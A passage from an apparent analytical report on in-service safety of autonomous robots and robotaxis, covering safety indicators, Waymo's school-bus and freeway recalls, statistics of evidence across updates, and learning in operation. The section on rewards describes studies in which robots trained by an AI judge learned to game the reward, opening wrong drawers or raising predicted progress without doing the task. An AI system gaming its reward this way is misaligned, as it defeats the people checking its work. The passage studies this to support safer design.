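Repairs can do similar damage. A technician who refits the camera two degrees too high raises its view by 14 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres, perhaps enough for the camera to miss someone lying on the floor. IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), a white paper from two vehicle testing and inspection associations, warns that automated driving systems are sensitive to the condition of the vehicle and its sensors. Manufacturers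 also update these systems far more often than they updated older vehicle systems.

The surroundings can change while the robot stays the same. When the storeroom becomes a children's clinic, the robot will meet more children, who are short and tend to run. People may also start using the robot differently, for instance by stacking boxes on it that block its camera.

The requirement changes when a new law takes effect or people learn of a new hazard. If another hospital reports that patients fall when a parked robot blocks the handrail, this hospital needs a rule about handrails, even though nothing in its own corridors has changed. Regulators can also become less tolerant of a known problem. In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said he wanted to make clear that getting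 in the way of emergency crews was not acceptable.

Traditional certification is poorly suited to all this. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that it often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the system's life.

### From assumptions to indicators

A safety case contains many assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. Fisher and colleagues propose extracting them into a model that the machine can check itself against. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the machine could alert its operator or rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but has drifted out of calibration is harder to notice. Fisher and colleagues expect the machine only to detect that it is leaving the limits of its certification, not to recertify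 itself after a change.

People can monitor assumptions too. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that the claim may be false. The number of deliveries per hour isn't a safety performance indicator, because it could halve without making any safety claim false. Each indicator also needs a response agreed in advance, or the hospital will be debating what to do while the robot is still operating.

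For the brakes, the claim is that the robot can slow at a rate of at least 1.0 m/s² with a full load. The supplier could check this by using the laser scanner to measure how quickly the robot slows as it approaches a wall. Wheel sensors would be less reliable, because on a wet floor the wheels may stop while the robot slides. Only full-strength stops with a heavy load would count. If the robot makes no such stop in a week, it could do a test stop at night in an empty corridor.

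| Measured braking | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 1.1 m/s² | None |
| 1.0 to 1.1 m/s² | A technician replaces the brakes within two weeks |
| 0.7 to 1.0 m/s² | The robot limits itself to 0.8 m/s until a technician has replaced the brakes |
| Below 0.7 m/s² | The robot moves slowly to the nearest marked bay and stays there |

The speed limit in the third row comes from the separation formula. At 0.8 m/s, even a robot that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs just under 4 metres of separation, including the detection allowance, which is again within the camera's range.

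If new brakes achieve 1.3 m/s² and lose 0.02 m/s² a month, the robot will reach the first trigger after ten months, five months before the claim becomes false. A hospital that counted only collisions might not discover the wear until a robot injured a patient. If the brakes on all the robots reach the trigger after five months, the supplier should also change the maintenance schedule, because its assumption about wear was wrong.

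An indicator that counts events has to allow for chance. Suppose the robots normally block a bed team about once a week. If these events are independent, five or more in one week would happen by chance about once every five years, so five is a reasonable trigger. If an update raises the true rate to five a week, the hospital has a 56% chance of reaching the trigger in the first week and an 81% chance of reaching it within the first two. A trigger of three would detect the problem sooner but give a false alarm about every twelve weeks, and staff might learn to ignore it. More serious events, such as knocking over a patient, should trigger a response the first time they happen.

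Indicators cover only the claims that somebody thought to write down. Nobody would have set one for handrails, so the hospital also needs an easy way for nurses and cleaners to report anything odd.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and to remain stopped. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past buses that were displaying these signals.

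NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had not caused this problem before. Then Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

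| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it, the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
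| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, and that case never led to a police citation. The company noticed that events were increasing and fixed the cause it found, but it didn't finish the update until eight weeks after the first case. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so it drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

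The fault looks like an insufficiency of specification that had been present for some time. Waymo had one rule about stopping for school buses and another about not impeding them, and the software could put the second above the first. The remedy gave the stopping rule priority. Engineers who reviewed only the prediction component they had changed in the August release could easily have missed the effect on how the vehicles behaved around school buses.

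The incidents continued in 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which shows that people break this law too, but a careful and competent driver wouldn't.

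In this incident, the car's software stopped correctly and a person made the error. The November remedy could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the incident. The requirement should therefore apply to the whole service, including its staff: "When a school bus displays flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the car shall stop and stay stopped until both have ended." To meet it, Waymo could have the software refuse a remote instruction to proceed while the car's cameras detect a stop arm. This would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken arm, but a second person could check before releasing the car.

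By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed or established what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

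Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, so the cars had fewer chances to pass a bus than eight months would suggest. A citation also requires somebody to record and report the event.

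Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) but keeps the total number of incidents confidential. If the cars encountered 3,000 stopped buses and passed none, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than one in a thousand. The evidence would be weaker if many of those encounters were with the same few buses.

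### Restricting operation until there is a fix

A developer can often reduce a risk well before it can fix the cause. Correspondence published by NHTSA shows that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when pupils were getting on and off buses, and the district repeated the request in January. The restriction would have lost Waymo some business each school day, but it would have worked whatever was causing the incidents. It seems reasonable to ask for this once a first remedy has failed, especially as a child hidden by the bus may step out too late for any car to stop.

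NHTSA describes other cases in which Waymo restricted its cars while it worked on a full remedy. Waymo found that its software could let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water. By 20 April 2026, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. When cars drove into closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

Waymo later returned to the freeways, and the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It then issued another recall of 4,488 vehicles and is still working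 on a remedy. On the same day, it recalled the same number of vehicles because they might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. It had already fixed that problem.

A developer needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting a restriction. For closed lanes, it could require the new software to handle 300 varied closures without a mistake, with a safety driver on board. This would show with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than 1% of such closures. That is still a high failure rate where people are working on the road, so the developer would also need simulations and closed-course tests.

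### Duties to monitor, report and update

Several parties are responsible for safety in later life. IAMTS and CITA describe manufacturers and national authorities monitoring products on the market, while owners must have their vehicles inspected. For the hospital robot, the supplier can compare brake wear across every hospital it serves, but only this hospital knows that it has opened a children's clinic. Their contract should state who monitors each indicator.

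The UN rules adopted in June 2026 place most of the responsibility on manufacturers. They must run an audited safety management system that covers the automated driving system's whole life, and must continuously monitor and report on the driving system's performance (UN News, 2026). According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Good monitoring is therefore very important, because a vehicle may enter service without having passed a fixed test of, for example, how it behaves around school buses.

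The draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, includes templates for reports and thresholds for "critical occurrences". But the summary also lists system updates, thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring among the subjects for further work. Until the UN group settles these, two manufacturers could report very different numbers of events for equally safe cars.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a controlled process for issuing software updates, track the software in each vehicle type, and check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's working party has since adopted amendments on software identification and updates. The required check is useful, but it depends on engineers foreseeing an update's effects, which Waymo's August release suggests can be hard.

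Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives the government powers to demand safety data, enforce compliance and impose sanctions once a vehicle is in use, and provides for independent investigations. The draft safety principles don't mention software updates because the government thinks it is better to cover them in the conditions attached to each authorisation. According to *Automated vehicles*, these conditions can require the company responsible for a vehicle to keep it up to date and share what it learns from incidents. The regulator might also use the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or punish a company.

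British ministers must publish an annual report on the whole fleet. This can reveal slow trends, such as a gradual rise in injuries to cyclists, but it is too infrequent for software faults. Software with Waymo's original school-bus fault was in widespread use for about two months, and a yearly average that included ten good months could hide such a fault. The government is still choosing its measures, and it would do well to include some that the regulator can check every week.

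In the United States, NHTSA has mostly relied on recalls but is now planning rules on how automated vehicles must behave. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure each one. Officials want to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether their vehicles comply.

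The UN's approach lacks clear tests that developers could work to and repeat after every update. A test with a stopped school bus might have exposed the August fault before release, but only if the scenario led the software to calculate that the car was in the way. A test of the car alone would not have revealed the remote assistant's mistake. A fixed list of tests also becomes outdated as people discover new hazards, so regulators would still need reports from the road.

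### How much driving is enough

Rare events are the biggest problem for a developer who wants to use driving records as evidence. The rule of thumb from the robot detector's tests also applies to miles. If a car has a death rate of *p* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% after about 3 ÷ *p* miles.

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). To show that its death rate was lower, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. If even one death occurred, it would need to drive further.

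At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take over two and a half years to drive 275 million miles, and its software would keep changing. The release that caused the school-bus fault and the release that fixed it were 11 weeks apart. If Waymo updated its software no more often than that, it would still use about a dozen versions in that time. If it counted only miles driven by the latest version, it would never reach the total. A larger fleet would accumulate miles faster, but it would also expose more people to a bad release.

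Developers can collect enough data on frequent events much sooner. A fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a week meets 3,000 in six weeks. Developers can check a new version's behaviour fairly quickly by counting red lights run, hard braking and pedestrians passed too closely. These counts don't directly measure deaths, and a car might improve on all of them while becoming more likely to make some rare, fatal mistake. IAMTS and CITA conclude that nobody can give valid statistical proof of a vehicle's performance before it goes on the market, which is a good reason to keep collecting evidence afterwards.

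### When evidence carries over to a new version

Discarding all the earlier miles after every update would be wasteful. A fix to the passenger's screen probably has no effect on braking, and even a new planner may drive almost exactly like the old one. But simply adding the miles together would count miles driven by the old version as if the new one had driven them.

Engineers can be too optimistic about a new version if they start from what they believe about the old one and add the new test results. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-better One* that this can happen even when engineers are certain that the new version is better.

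Suppose engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the old version has a flaw that kills someone every 20 million miles, and that without this flaw it never kills anyone. The new version drives 100 million miles without a death.

| If the flaw exists, the new version kills someone | Chance of the flaw after the test | Expected deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 million miles, as before | 0.07% | 0.004 |
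| Every 100 million miles, thanks to the update | 3.9% | 0.039 |

In the first row, the flaw would almost certainly have killed someone during the test, so the clean record nearly rules it out. In the second row, the update has made the flaw rarer, so it could easily have gone unnoticed in the test. Engineers who assumed the new version behaved like the old one would expect about a tenth as many deaths as they should, even though the update was an improvement.

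Conservative Bayesian methods avoid this by using only beliefs that engineers can defend, and then assuming the worst case that fits them. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied such a method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In a simple version, engineers start with a confidence *θ* that the death rate is no higher than some strict target *ε*. They want to show that it is below a looser limit *p*. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence is at least:

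θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The formula assumes that the car either only just meets the strict target or only just fails the looser limit, which makes the two possibilities as hard as possible to tell apart. Suppose *p* is the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock and *ε* is half that rate.

| Starting confidence that the rate is at most half the human one | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is below the human one |
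|---|---|
| 50% | 540 million |
| 80% | 286 million |
| 90% | 137 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers can use the old version's record to justify their starting confidence in the new one. If they are 95% confident that the old version met the strict target, and 95% confident that the new one is no worse, the two doubts add up to at most 10%. They can then be at least 90% confident that the new version meets the target before it has driven anywhere, and they need 137 million more miles instead of 275 million.

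This works only if the old version was comfortably safer than the limit. If the strict target and the looser limit are the same, the worst-case cars on either side of it are almost equally likely to drive any distance without a death, so no amount of such driving will raise confidence. Developers also need separate evidence that the new version is no worse. They can replay old journeys through the new software, repeat every test that an earlier version failed, and examine each case where the two versions would act differently. The two versions must be compared on the same kind of driving, since a million miles on city streets provide little evidence of how safe a new version will be in its first week on a freeway.

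Small doubts about updates also add up. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that one version is safe enough, issues an update every month, and is 99% sure each time that the update did no harm. After a year, its confidence in the current version could be as low as 83% unless it has gathered new evidence.

A developer can keep some of its safety evidence valid after updates by designing the machine so that the most important safety functions rarely change. The hospital's supplier could put the emergency stop in a small, separate controller that uses only the laser scanner and the brakes. The stopping tests would still apply after an update to the route planner, as long as the planner can't override the controller or drive the robot faster than the tests covered. The evidence about giving way to bed teams would not carry over so easily, because that behaviour depends on the planner. The supplier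 could try the update on one robot for a few weeks, on a route where a porter can walk behind it, before installing it on the others.

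## Why learning in operation makes required behaviour harder to define

Engineers finish a new route planner before the supplier tries it on one robot in the ward. A robot that learns in operation changes how it makes decisions based on experience it gathers while the hospital is using it, so there may never be a finished version to try. How much this matters depends on what can change and whether anyone checks the change before it takes effect.

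### Four kinds of learning

| Kind | What can change between tests | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | The supplier trains a person detector once, before delivery |
| Fleet-trained release | Nothing, until engineers release a version they have tested | Recordings from many hospitals help to train next year's detector |
| Bounded adaptation | A few parameters, within fixed limits | The robot adjusts its estimate of its own braking, but only between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s² |
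| Continual retraining | Possibly all of the decision-making | The robot retrains every night on the day's deliveries |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned AI stays the same in use, while learning AI keeps changing. Frozen models and fleet-trained releases are learned AI, because developers can assess each version before anyone relies on it. A continually retrained system is learning AI. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of such a system, so developers have to show that the learning itself is safe. It regards how to show this as a research topic, and suggests that learning systems may need new rules, such as recurrent certification.

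Bounded adaptation is also literally learning AI, but it is much easier to assess because engineers can test the machine across the whole permitted range. Control engineers have done something similar for decades. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive controllers that adjust their parameters during operation, for example to keep a drone stable. The traditional versions work only if engineers already have a good mathematical model of the machine.

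The kind of learning a machine uses isn't always obvious. *VLRLA* (2026) presents a robot model whose parameters never change after deployment, but whose behaviour can still change from week to week because it draws on a memory of past interactions and the rewards that followed them. A buyer who asked only whether the parameters were frozen would correctly be told that they were, but would wrongly conclude that the robot's behaviour was fixed.

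### What is in use in 2026

Frozen models and tested releases are in ordinary service. The latest standard for aircraft collision avoidance uses risk models developed with machine learning, and robotaxi companies test new software before sending it to their fleets. Continual retraining is best documented in large trials with people standing by, and it is becoming common in research. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into movement, includes reinforcement learning from deployment among the ways to improve them.

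In one such trial, reported in *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of experience. Four robots restocked grocery shelves and fridges, and the others made tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packed shoes. All 16 shared one model, already trained on demonstrations and earlier attempts. Each robot sent its attempts to a central computer, which kept training the model and sent out a new version every 50 training steps. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and a person could take over when a robot needed correcting.

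The average score across the eight tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.95. On the four longer tasks, where a step that needed a second try earned half marks, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The robots also finished those tasks about 24 seconds faster than robots using a model trained only on demonstrations.

The results are impressive for four hours of practice, but none of the scores measures safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safe execution. A robot that sliced fruit beside someone's hand would earn the same reward as one that waited for the person to move away, as long as both made the juice.

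### The argument that learning is harder

The case for treating learning as a separate problem has six premises:

1. Learning replaces the machine that engineers tested with a different one.
2. The machine's own behaviour determines what data it learns from.
3. Training maximises a reward, which is not the same as meeting the safety requirement.
4. New learning can erase old skills.
5. Machines of the same model can drift apart.
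6. New abilities can create hazards that were not in the original analysis.

If these are true, developers can't rely on the machine's design to make up for gaps in its written requirements. Every specification has gaps. A frozen machine behaves in those gaps as it did during testing, but in a machine that keeps learning, any behaviour that nobody wrote down may change.

### Testing a machine that keeps changing

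Rueß and Burton point out that certification currently assumes a correct and complete specification before operation begins, whereas a self-learning system adds uncertainty about how its behaviour will develop. If the hospital's robots retrain every night and people approach them 200 times a day, each version has only one day to gather evidence. Even a day without failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1.5%, while the supplier's target for missed people was one in a million. Records from earlier versions count as evidence only if retraining did not change the relevant behaviour.

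Retraining can also make a machine worse at its task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a trial in which up to 96 robots learned from their pooled attempts, which operators marked as successes or failures. When all 96 robots contributed, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. When only eight contributed, the success rates for that task and for assembling a stool fell below their starting levels. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have collected enough varied successes to learn from.

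### Learning from a biased sample

The data a robot learns from in operation isn't a random sample of the world. In an earlier stage of the same project, the researchers trained the model on human corrections to a single robot. This sometimes made the model worse at the three harder tasks, possibly because it had fitted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's way of working.

The hospital robot would have a similar problem with rare harms. Suppose one close pass in 2,000 makes somebody stumble. There is a 78% chance that nobody will stumble in the first 500 close passes, so passing closely would probably look harmless in the robot's records. The robot also affects whom it meets. If nervous patients start staying in their rooms, it will meet fewer of the frail people who are most at risk, and the corridor will look safer in the data.

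### Rewards met in unintended ways

Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another's work from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to train a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then tested the result on a real arm. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
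|---|---|---|
| Before training with rewards | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward from the AI judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward from the simulator's record of whether the task succeeded | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward from the AI judge, with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With the AI judge, the robot got better at the task but opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often. A developer could easily have missed this, because the success rate had risen and the judge was generally good at telling successes from failures. Most failed attempts achieved very little, and the judge correctly scored them low. But it gave much higher scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, because these looked like progress.

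The mathematics explains why both outcomes became more common. When training also penalises large departures from the robot's earlier behaviour, the ideal result is

new share ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ λ)

where λ sets how strongly the training holds the robot to that earlier behaviour. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 10% of attempts, the wrong one in 10% and neither in 80%. The judge gives 0.7 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for opening neither. If λ is 0.55, training triples the weight of both drawers relative to opening neither, and each drawer's share rises to about 21%.

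Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict correctly, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the robot's rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. Their remedy was to redraw the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that the robot got no reward for moving the wrong drawer.

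General-purpose AI models may be worse at assessing a robot's progress. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots that learned from such models' scores often raised their predicted progress without doing the task. Similarly, a hospital robot rewarded for a photograph of a parcel at the nurses' station might learn to leave parcels in the doorway, where the camera has a better view.

Opening the wrong drawer isn't dangerous in itself, and the trials were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the training increased a failure that the developers hadn't meant to reward, even though a reward for opening drawers is simpler than one for behaving safely on a ward.

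### Forgetting

Engineers call the sudden loss of old skills during new training "catastrophic forgetting". In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model five tasks in sequence on a real robot arm. After the whole sequence, the model averaged 31.4 points out of 100 and scored zero on the second task. Separate models trained on one task each had averaged 86.9. With replay, a technique that mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training, the average was 97.2.

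Forgetting is a weaker objection than it used to be. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found in simulation that large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when training replayed about a fifth of the old data, and fairly little with 2%. Without replay they still forgot badly, although a little retraining quickly restored the lost skills. The method in *ACCRUE* (2026) reduced a measure of final forgetting from 0.529 to 0.037 in one test. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a robot's own attempts tends to preserve old skills better than further training on examples.

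However, these results mostly concern skills, and a robot can remember how to do a task while forgetting how to do it safely. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that methods that reduce forgetting don't reliably preserve safety. In *SafeAdapt* (2026), unrestricted adaptation to a new task could erase safe behaviour from an earlier one. The paper's remedy has a mathematical guarantee but works only for problems with a limited number of possible situations and actions.

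Coursey and colleagues tested existing methods on simulated robots. One robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. Another had to move objects without tipping over a coffee mug. The methods generally could not respect the safety limits and avoid forgetting what had been learned at the same time.

Replay may also miss the situations that matter most for safety, because they are rare. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 recordings, of which ten show a patient on the floor, and the supplier keeps a random 2% for replay. The sample has an 82% chance of including none of the ten. The supplier could choose to keep all ten, but only if someone has recognised that they matter and the hospital hasn't deleted them to protect patients' privacy. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that developers should reassess old safety labels as conditions change, since a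 pass that was safe with new brakes may not be safe once they have worn.

### Drifting apart and gaining abilities

*When Robots Sleep* (2026) describes household robots that adapt to one person's routines, and assistive robots that adjust as a user's movement changes. Such adaptation could be very useful, but two robots that left the factory identical would come to behave differently. Even in the 96-robot trial, where all the robots on a task shared one model, some could be running different versions of it at once.

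Robots that learn separately can drift apart in behaviour, which makes their evidence harder to pool. If six identical hospital robots each complete 500 approaches without a failure, the hospital can pool all 3,000 and be 95% confident that their failure rate is below 0.1%. If each robot has learned separately, the hospital can use only that robot's own 500 approaches, and the limit rises to 0.6%. Staff would also have to remember how each robot behaves, such as which ones wait at corners.

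Regulators have known about this problem for some time. When a UN working party discussed Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), an expert from the car parts industry said regulators needed to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to whole fleets.

The premise about new abilities rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes designs in which a robot's library of skills keeps growing, and each new skill may need its own hazard analysis. A robot can also use a skill in the wrong situation. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026), a robot learned to unscrew a jar's lid and later to lift a lid off. It then sometimes tried to lift a lid that was still locked on. If the hospital robot learned to nudge swing doors open with its cabinet, it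 would no longer have to wait for a porter. But its original hazard analysis wouldn't include a patient standing behind the door, because the robot couldn't open doors at the time.

### Whether learning is only frequent updating

All software changes, and for fleet-trained releases, learning is largely a faster way to update it. Engineers can test a new version on old skills before anyone uses it, look for new abilities, update the hazard analysis, and give every robot the same version. The FAA adds that data from service helps developers notice deficiencies quickly. But the problems with rewards and biased data remain, because engineers who tested only the success rate would have approved the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

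The objection fails when a new version starts work before anyone has tested it, as in the trial by Wang and colleagues, where people supervised the robots instead. The FAA notes that the need to assess each update limits how often a developer can release one. Faster testing would ease this limit. If the supplier could run thorough simulated tests every night, nightly retraining would be much closer to ordinary updating, though the tests would still cover only the behaviour that somebody had thought to specify.

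An ordinary update has an author who can explain what changed, but knowing what changed does not ensure that its effects are caught before release. This makes authorship a weaker distinction from learning in operation than it sounds. Waymo's engineers knew they had changed their prediction software in August 2025, but the effect on how the company's vehicles responded to stopped school buses still reached the road.

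### Whether a licence would be enough

People also learn on the job. A new driver passes one test, then picks up skills and bad habits over decades, and nobody retests them after every journey. Demanding more of a machine may seem unfair.

The comparison with human drivers shows that a requirement can stay fixed while the driver changes. A novice and a driver with thirty years' experience must both stop at a red light. The comparison also shows that society tolerates some unsupervised learning, and that experience usually makes drivers safer.

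A driving test is less useful for approving machines than for approving people. The ITF argues that AI systems make decisions fundamentally differently from people, and that separate rules for drivers and vehicles don't suit a vehicle that is also the driver. A person who learns to park in a tight space doesn't forget how to stop for pedestrians, but a retrained model might. Human drivers also have reasons to be careful that an examiner doesn't need to test, such as not wanting to hurt anyone. And when a fleet shares a model that keeps retraining, unsafe behaviour can spread to every vehicle within hours.

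Human licences are stricter where mistakes could kill many people. Airline pilots, for example, have regular simulator checks throughout their careers. The FAA's idea of recurrent certification would treat a learning system more like a pilot than a motorist.

### The robot that learns to pass closer

Suppose the hospital's supplier lets the robots learn how to get past people in corridors. The original planner always left one metre of clearance and waited if there wasn't enough room. The new one learns from a reward that penalises each second of delay and adds a larger penalty for touching anyone. The table shows the average penalty per pass, in seconds, for three sizes of contact penalty. The figures are invented.

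| Clearance | Average delay | Chance of contact | Contact counts as 1,000 s | Contact counts as 10,000 s | Contact counts as 100,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 6 s | 1 in 100,000 | 6.01 | 6.1 | **7** |
| 0.6 m | 3 s | 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | **4** | 13 |
| 0.3 m | 1 s | 1 in 1,000 | **2** | 11 | 101 |

The bold figures are the lowest in each column. If the penalty for a contact is 1,000 seconds, the robots will learn to pass at 30 centimetres. With 200 passes a day, they save about 17 minutes a day and touch somebody roughly every five days. Whoever chose the penalty in effect chose the clearance too, perhaps without realising it.

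A larger penalty would help, but the robots have to learn the risk from experience. After 1,000 passes at 30 centimetres, there is still a 37% chance that they have touched nobody. The reward also leaves out harm without contact, such as when a patient flinches and falls.

The hospital already has several requirements that might prevent such close passes.

| Requirement | What happens at 30 cm |
|---|---|
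| When a person walks towards the moving robot, the robot shall stop before they meet | The robot complies if the person is walking past its side |
| The robot shall be able to stop within the clear floor it can detect | The robot complies, because the floor ahead is clear |
| The robot shall limit the force of any contact | The robot complies unless it hits someone too hard |
| The robot shall slow down near anyone on crutches | The robot complies if it slows down, however close it passes |
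| The robot shall leave room for a drip stand | The robot fails, if someone has defined "room" and the patient has a drip stand |

The new behaviour violates only the last requirement, which protects only some patients. None of the requirements covers a deaf visitor who steps sideways without hearing the robot, or an oxygen tube that snags on the corner of the cabinet. An early version of the specification made the robot stop whenever anyone came within a metre. That would have prevented the close passes, but it also made the robot block the emergency team.

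Nobody wrote a requirement about passing distance because the original planner was designed to always leave a metre, which protected patients. Once the robots could learn, that protection disappeared, though the robots broke no rule that applied to most patients.

The missing requirement could read: "While passing a person, the robot shall stay at least 0.8 metres from them and from anything they are holding or connected to. If there is not enough room, it shall wait where it does not block the way." The supplier could have found the gap before turning on the learning by listing what the original robot always did and asking ward staff which of those behaviours they would miss.

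### What stays fixed when the machine changes

The passing requirement would make equal sense for a robot that no longer learns, a robot that retrained last night, or a porter with a trolley. The hospital doesn't have to revise it when the robot learns a different way to plan its route.

This is another reason to state requirements as behaviour visible from outside the robot. If the supplier had required the planner's clearance setting to be one metre, a learned planner might lack that setting or no longer use it. Requirements on the robot's parts can still refer to frames, sensors and planners, but the supplier must derive those requirements again when learning changes how the parts work.

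The requirement must also apply while the robot is learning. A robot that tests whether a clearance of 0.3 metres is safe by trying it has already put a real patient at risk. Coursey and colleagues want safety limits to hold throughout learning, although their experiments enforce them only on average. An average would not protect the hospital's patients, because a robot that made half its passes at 1.3 metres and half at 0.3 metres would still average 0.8 metres.

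The hospital therefore needs a second requirement that covers learning: "No trial or learned change shall cause the robot to break a safety requirement, however much time it saves." Enforcing this will take technical limits on what the robot can change. The robot could still learn to save time within those limits, for example by avoiding the main corridor during visiting hours.

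## Limits on what a system may learn to do

The hospital has ruled that no learned change may break a safety requirement, and the supplier can enforce this in three ways. It can freeze the robot's software until someone approves a new version. It can let the robot learn within a range of changes approved in advance. Or it can let the robot learn more freely and put a fixed mechanism between the planner and the motors to block dangerous commands, whatever the planner has learned. Regulators of cars and aircraft mostly insist on freezing, while American medical regulators accept approved ranges. The fixed mechanism comes from control engineering, and a supplier can combine it with either of the other two methods.

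### Freezing the approved version

Vehicle regulators have been wary of systems that learn in operation for years. A UN working party discussed such learning in connection with *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. OICA, the carmakers' association, agreed that a new version of AI software should be approved before deployment if it affects the vehicle's approval. The next year, the working party considered CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). France welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles.

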